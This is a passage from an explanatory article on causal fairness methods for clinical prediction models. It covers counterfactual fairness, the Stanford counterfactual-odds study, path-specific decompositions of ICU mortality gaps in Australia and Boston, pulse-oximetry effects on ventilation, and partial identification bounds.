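1. **Infer the background variables.** Her level is 30 above the female baseline of 65, so U = 30.
2. **Change the attribute.** Replace "female" with "male" in the equations and leave U alone.
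3. **Predict again.** Her creatinine would be 85 + 30 = 115, and the network makes a new prediction from that value.

A network that flags everyone above 100 does not flag this woman but would flag her if she were a man with equally damaged kidneys, so it is not counterfactually fair. Withholding her sex from the network would not help, because the right baseline to subtract depends on sex. Kusner and colleagues make the same point about car insurance. If drivers of one race prefer red cars but are no more dangerous, a price based on car colour alone overcharges them, and in a linear model adding race as an input removes the overcharge. With real data, the first step usually gives a range of plausible values for U rather than a single number.

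Changing the entry for sex and leaving creatinine at 95 would be a different test. The clinical toolkit *FairLogue* (2026) runs this second kind of audit by randomly reassigning patients' identities while holding their treatment and other characteristics constant. Such an audit misses effects that reach the prediction through a blood test.

A prediction is always counterfactually fair if it uses only variables that the protected attribute does not affect. Few entries in a hospital record qualify, since sex, age and race can influence most diagnoses and test results. Kusner and colleagues therefore infer the background variables and train the predictor on those. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (2026) describes how to measure a trained model's departure from counterfactual fairness by counting how often its decisions switch when the attribute is changed. If a network clears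 80 patients but would flag 8 of them after that change, its positive switch rate is 10%.

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that counterfactual fairness adds little to demographic parity, a much simpler criterion. As with DANN's representations, if the background variables have the same distribution in every group, a counterfactually fair network flags the same share of each. Silva, a co-author of the 2017 paper, disputes the equivalence in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024). The argument does fail when groups differ in something that the attribute did not cause. If one ethnic group is younger for historical reasons, a network that uses only age can be counterfactually fair and still flag fewer of its members. Without such a difference, counterfactual fairness has the same drawback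 in medicine as demographic parity.

### Whether a patient's race or sex can be changed

Kusner and colleagues describe the change of attribute as an outside agent setting its value, as in a randomised experiment, but no experiment can assign people a race. Kasirzadeh and Smart argue in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) that researchers must first choose which alternative worlds to consider and how to judge which is closest to the actual one.

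Suppose a Black woman lives far from a hospital in a historically segregated district, and doctors found her cancer late. A white version of her living in the same house would still have advanced cancer, but one who had grown up elsewhere might have been diagnosed earlier. The definition of counterfactual fairness does not specify which version to use, and a network could pass with one and fail with the other. Kusner and colleagues do hold that if race is a protected attribute, the mother's race should be too. But the further back the change in race goes, the less the alternative person resembles the patient.

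Sex and age raise similar problems. A woman with ovarian cancer has no obvious male counterpart. A 25-year-old version of a 75-year-old patient could be someone who has lived 50 fewer years or someone born 50 years later, and the two would have different medical histories.

Ordinary claims of discrimination, however, already rely on such comparisons. To say that a doctor dismissed a patient's pain because of her race is to say that the doctor would have taken a white patient's pain seriously. Researchers can make this narrower change, for instance by giving doctors written cases that differ only in the stated race. Many of the effects that researchers estimate are also weighted averages of outcomes in real patients, so someone who rejects the idea of changing a person's race can still read them as comparisons between similar patients, although they then lose their causal meaning.

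The objection is therefore strongest when a model treats race as a single variable that changes a person's whole life, as most clinical studies do. It is weakest when researchers specify what changes, such as the race a doctor perceives or the reading a device gives.

### When the outcome itself would differ

Suppose that a man has an 8% risk of a heart attack and would have a 4% risk as a woman. Counterfactual fairness requires the same prediction in both cases, so at least one of the two predictions must be wrong. Pfohl, Duan and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Fair Clinical Risk Prediction*, consider this the wrong demand for clinical models, because both overestimates and underestimates of risk can harm patients. They propose individual equalized counterfactual odds, which extends equalized odds to single patients:

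P(Ŷ_a | x, a, Y_a = y) = P(Ŷ_a′ | x, a, Y_a′ = y)

Here Y_a is the patient's outcome with attribute a. The predictions have to match only when the actual and counterfactual outcomes match. If the man would have had a heart attack and his female counterpart would not, their predictions may differ.

The researchers had no established causal model of hospital records, so they assumed a simple graph. In it, the sensitive attribute and unobserved background variables produce both the patient's record and the outcome, and nothing else connects the record to the outcome. They trained a variational autoencoder, whose encoder compresses a patient's record into a short list of numbers that stand for the background variables. Its decoder reconstructs the record and the outcome from those numbers and the attribute. To create a counterfactual patient, the researchers kept the numbers, changed the attribute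 and ran the decoder again. During training, a penalty based on maximum mean discrepancy reduces differences in the distribution of the numbers between groups, so that they do not simply store the attribute.

The predictor h is a separate network, and its loss has three terms:

L = J(h(x, a), y) + λ₁ · Σ J(h(x′, a′), y′) + λ₂ · Σ [y = y′] · (logit h(x′, a′) − logit h(x, a))²

J is cross-entropy, and x′ and y′ are the generated record and outcome for attribute a′. The first term rewards accurate predictions for the real patient, and the second does the same for the counterfactual patients. The third penalises the difference in log-odds between the two predictions, but only if the outcomes match. For example, predictions of 20% and 30% have log-odds of −1.39 and −0.85, which gives a penalty of 0.29.

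Pfohl and colleagues applied this to 129,633 patients admitted to Stanford's hospitals, of whom 20.1% stayed at least seven days and 2.3% died in hospital. They trained separate models for race and ethnicity, gender, and age. The table shows the AUROC at several values of λ₂.

| Outcome | Attribute | Ordinary training | λ₂ = 0 | λ₂ = 1 | λ₂ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long stay | Race or ethnicity | 0.851 | 0.843 | 0.845 | 0.843 |
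| Long stay | Gender | 0.851 | 0.840 | 0.839 | 0.835 |
| Long stay | Age | 0.851 | 0.822 | 0.836 | 0.835 |
| Death | Race or ethnicity | 0.893 | 0.859 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| Death | Gender | 0.893 | 0.879 | 0.872 | 0.760 |
| Death | Age | 0.893 | 0.869 | 0.822 | 0.810 |

Without the penalty, the models for long stays predicted a lower risk for Black patients when their race was changed to any other group, even when the outcome stayed the same. The penalty greatly reduced such differences and lowered AUROC only slightly. AUROC fell much more in the models for deaths. With race as the attribute and the strongest penalty, it fell from 0.869 to 0.768 for white patients and from 0.900 to 0.813 for Asian patients. It fell only from 0.899 to 0.890 for Black patients, but the test set contained about ten deaths in that group.

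Some of the loss in AUROC is unrelated to fairness. For deaths with age as the attribute, both λ₁ and λ₂ were zero in the first fair model, yet its AUROC was 0.024 below that of the ordinarily trained model. The predictor received the autoencoder's compressed representation of the record instead of the full record, which had 368,117 possible entries. The researchers also kept the version with the smallest differences between actual and counterfactual predictions rather than the most accurate one.

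The penalty may also be closer to the original criterion than Pfohl and colleagues intended. A predictor has to score patients before their outcomes are known. Since only 2.3% of patients die, the patient and the counterfactual both survive in nearly every pair, and the third term pushes their scores together. With a strong enough penalty, the network gives a patient almost the same score whatever the attribute, even when the risks differ. That would be a problem for age, since 0.7% of patients aged 18 to 29 died, compared with 3.6% of those aged 65 to 89.

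Counterfactual outcomes are also partly random, because the software draws each one from the predicted risk. If a patient died and had a 30% predicted risk of death in every group, their counterfactual counterpart would usually survive, even though the attribute made no difference to the risk.

### Splitting a gap into three effects

A less demanding approach asks how an attribute comes to be associated with an outcome, and constrains only the paths that people judge unfair. This is path-specific fairness. Researchers usually sort the variables into four sets: the sensitive attribute, the outcome, mediators and confounders. Mediators are variables that the attribute may affect, such as chronic illness. Confounders are associated with the attribute but not caused by it, which is how researchers often treat age when they study race. A gap between two groups then has three parts:

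- **The direct effect** is the part that does not pass through any recorded mediator.
- **The indirect effect** passes through the mediators.
- **The spurious effect** comes from differences in the confounders. The difference in outcomes is real, but the attribute does not cause it.

Suppose the risk of death is 20% in group A and 11% in group B. Researchers can move from one figure to the other by changing one part at a time:

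| Direct path as in | Mediators as in | Confounders as in | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | A | 20% |
| B | A | A | 17% |
| B | B | A | 13% |
| B | B | B | 11% |

The 9-point gap therefore consists of a direct effect of 3 points, an indirect effect of 4 and a spurious effect of 2. Only the first and last risks are directly observable. To estimate the 17%, researchers take each patient in A, find the risk among patients in B with the same age and illnesses, and average the results. For the 13%, they keep the ages of the patients in A but give them the illnesses typical of people in B at those ages. In general,

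risk = Σ P(death | d, z, w) · P(w | m, z) · P(z | c)

where the sum runs over all values of the confounders z and the mediators w, and d, m and c are the groups in the first three columns of the table.

The split between direct and indirect effects can depend on which path is changed first. If changing the mediators first lowered the risk from 20% to 15%, and changing the direct path then lowered it to 13%, the indirect effect would be 5 points and the direct effect 2. The order matters when the effects interact, for instance if a chronic illness is more dangerous in one group than in the other.

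### Deaths in intensive care in Australia and Boston

In *An Algorithmic Approach for Causal Health Equity*, Plečko, Secombe and colleagues (2025) used this method to study deaths in hospital after admission to intensive care. They compared Indigenous with non-Indigenous patients among 1,035,890 people in Australia, and African-American with white patients among 38,844 people at a Boston hospital. In the table, a positive number means higher mortality among minority patients.

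| Part of the gap, in percentage points | Australia | Boston |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious effect | −1.8 | −1.1 |
| Indirect effect | +2.7 | +1.3 |
| Direct effect | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Total | +0.4 | −0.8 |

The total mortality gap has opposite signs in Australia and the United States, but each part of it has the same sign in both countries. Minority patients were younger, by 13.6 years in Australia and 6.3 in Boston, which lowered their mortality. Their worse chronic health and more urgent admissions raised it. A hospital that looked only at the total gap in Boston might conclude that African-American patients had no disadvantage.

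The negative direct effect is surprising because it means minority patients survived more often than majority patients of similar age and illness. Plečko and colleagues doubt that biology explains it, because it appeared in two populations with very different ancestry and mainly in patients admitted for medical reasons rather than surgery. They suggest instead that poor access to primary care sends minority patients to intensive care with conditions that a family doctor could have prevented or treated. These cases are less deadly than the average admission, so they lower the group's mortality.

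Admission figures partly support this explanation. Indigenous Australians were 182% more likely than other Australians to enter intensive care for a medical reason, but 14% less likely to enter after planned surgery. Across 12 combinations of age and admission type, the protective effect tended to be stronger where the excess in admissions was larger (correlation 0.45). Minority patients were also more likely to return to intensive care. If the explanation is right, the direct effect results from who enters the dataset, not from better treatment.

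*Causal Fairness for Survival Analysis* (Plečko, 2026) later tracked the direct, indirect and spurious effects over time in 249,958 Australian admissions. After 80 days, the survival gap between Indigenous and other patients was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The direct and spurious effects offset the indirect effect, which had already reduced Indigenous patients' survival by almost 3 percentage points at 50 days.

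A conventional analysis of similar patients gave a different result. *Twelve‐month mortality outcomes for Indigenous and non‐Indigenous people admitted to intensive care* covers 330,712 people admitted in Australia between 2017 and 2019. The risk of death within a year was about the same in both groups before adjustment, but 20% higher for Indigenous patients after adjustment for age, diagnosis, severity, remoteness, socioeconomic status and type of hospital. Either the longer follow-up or the different set of adjustments could explain the disagreement, so the protective direct effect is provisional until researchers know which does.

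### Oxygen readings and ventilation

A pulse oximeter estimates blood oxygen by shining light through the skin. It tends to overestimate oxygen in patients with dark skin, so a dangerously low level can look safe. *Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care* (Zhang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) examines whether this error changes who receives invasive ventilation, in which a machine breathes for the patient through a tube.

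Their graph has two sets of mediators. One contains two oxygen measurements, the oximeter reading and the more accurate level from an arterial blood sample, along with the difference between them. The other contains the remaining laboratory results and vital signs. The researchers estimated how ventilation would change if Black patients had the oxygen measurements of comparable white patients but kept all their other measurements. They used 37,222 admissions from eICU, a database of hospitals across the United States, and 4,897 from the Boston hospital.

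| Effect through the oxygen measurements, Black compared with white patients | eICU | Boston |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients ventilated | −0.21 points | −0.46 points |
| Length of first ventilation | +2.3 hours | +7.4 hours |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the measurements affected how long ventilation lasted but hardly affected whether doctors ventilated a patient, perhaps because doctors also consider other signs. When the researchers ignored the other laboratory results and vital signs, as some earlier research had done, the estimated effects changed in size and sometimes in direction.

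The results for duration are less certain than they appear. The published 95% interval for Boston runs from 6.9 to 7.9 hours, which is narrow for a few thousand patients whose time on a ventilator varies widely. It may describe the average of the researchers' 500 random resamples instead of the spread between them. If so, the correct interval would be about 22 times as wide (the square root of 500), and all four effects in the table would be compatible with zero.

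The effect also reflects real differences in patients' oxygen, not just the device's error, because the oxygen mediators include the true level in the blood. The study includes only patients who had an arterial blood test, so doctors could see their true oxygen level. An oximeter's mistake probably does the most harm to patients who never have the test.

### How the choice of graph changes the answer

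All these results depend on which variables researchers treat as mediators and which as confounders. Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms*, tested how much this matters using records of 299 patients with heart failure. They built one graph with a medical expert and the published literature. They also ran four causal discovery algorithms, which search for a graph that fits the statistical patterns in the data. The best algorithm found only 10 of the expert graph's 27 connections.

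The researchers then split the effect of gender on death using the expert graph and the graph from one of the algorithms.

| Effect of gender on death | Expert graph | Discovered graph |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | −6.88% | +3.17% |
| Indirect | −4.48% | +5.03% |

Both effects changed sign. Only ejection fraction, the share of blood the heart pumps out with each beat, was a mediator in both graphs. Every other mediator in the expert graph became a confounder in the discovered graph, so an audit would have attributed its contribution to a different cause.

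The estimates are too uncertain to interpret. With the expert graph, the standard deviations of both effects were above 39 percentage points, so the changes of sign could easily be due to chance. The expert graph is also not a reliable standard, because it reflects one expert's views and contains loops, which the method does not allow. The reclassification of the variables is the more important result, because it would change the meaning of an audit even with a very large sample.

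### Measuring care and training a model

Plečko distinguishes three tasks: detecting bias in existing outcomes or decisions, making fair predictions, and making fair decisions. The studies of intensive care, oximetry and heart failure address the first by measuring disparities in what happened to patients. Of the clinical studies described here, only the one from Stanford trained a model to be fair.

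The remedy for a disparity in care may lie outside the model, as with unequal access to dermatologists. If Indigenous patients enter intensive care with less deadly conditions, their risk of death is lower than their recorded illness suggests. A model that allows no direct effect of Indigenous status on its predictions would overestimate that risk. Plečko and colleagues instead built a map that tracks Indigenous admissions by region to show where primary care may be falling short. In parts of Western Australia, Indigenous people were up to ten times as likely as others to enter intensive care.

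Developers can apply the same decomposition to a model's scores by replacing the outcome with the score. In the example with a 9-point gap, suppose the percentages were average scores. If the developers judged that differences in illness should count but the direct path should not, they could penalise only the 3-point direct effect and keep the rest of the gap.

### Bounds when the data cannot settle the answer

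Some counterfactual quantities remain uncertain no matter how much data researchers collect. Suppose a network flags 20% of a group of women and would also flag 20% of them if they were men. The share whose decision would change could be anywhere from 0%, if the network would flag the same women in both cases, to 40%, if it would flag entirely different women. More data cannot narrow this range because nobody can observe the same woman as both a woman and a man.

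Partial identification reports such a range instead of a single number. In *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) take the causal graphs that fit the data and discard those that contradict expert knowledge. For each remaining graph, their software draws thousands of possible distributions of the hidden variables, along with equations that could have produced the data. It then computes the fairness measure for each draw and reports the interval containing 95% of the results. The method works for variables with a limited number of categories. The researchers prove that the hidden variables then need only a limited number of values, such as 17 when four two-valued variables share hidden causes.

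They tested the method on COMPAS, a program that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend, not on clinical data. For race, the interval for the spurious effect on the chance of a high score was fairly narrow, from 23 to 28 percentage points. For age, it was 42 points wide, too wide to support any conclusion. An interval establishes the direction of an effect if it excludes zero, but a model may still be unfair if the interval includes zero.

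The race result also shows a weakness of counterfactual fairness, which is that it depends on the assumed causal graph. The graph had no causal path from race to the score, so COMPAS counted as counterfactually fair by race even though African-American defendants received high scores far more often. A graph with an arrow from race to prior arrests could reverse that result. The intervals depend on how the software draws the hidden variables, so they can be narrower than the full range the data allow.

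### Assumptions that no dataset can test

Mesinovic and colleagues describe a hierarchy of questions about what is associated with what, what an action would change, and what would have happened otherwise. Each level needs more causal assumptions than the previous one, and counterfactual fairness belongs to the last. *KAISEN* (2026), a method for auditing clinical risk models, avoids counterfactual fairness because researchers rarely know the causal graph behind hospital records. It uses a simpler check on artificial data with known proxies for the sensitive attribute, and does not present the result as a causal effect in real patients.

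Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that their models are fair only relative to the autoencoder that generated the counterfactual patients. Another autoencoder could reproduce the Stanford records equally well but generate different counterfactuals, under which the same predictor could be unfair. Researchers cannot determine which autoencoder is right by comparing the generated patients with real ones, because no real patient has a recorded counterfactual.

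The decompositions require that no hidden variable affects both the attribute and the mediators, or both the mediators and the outcome. Plečko names two possible violations in the Australian data. Genetic variation may be related to both Indigenous status and disease, and living in a remote area may affect both how ill patients are on arrival and how they fare after discharge. Researchers can calculate how strong a hidden influence would have to be to overturn a result, but Plečko leaves such calculations for decompositions like these to future work. A weak influence could explain the direct effect on deaths in Australian hospitals, since an unrecorded difference that lowered Indigenous patients' mortality by half a percentage point would account for all of it.
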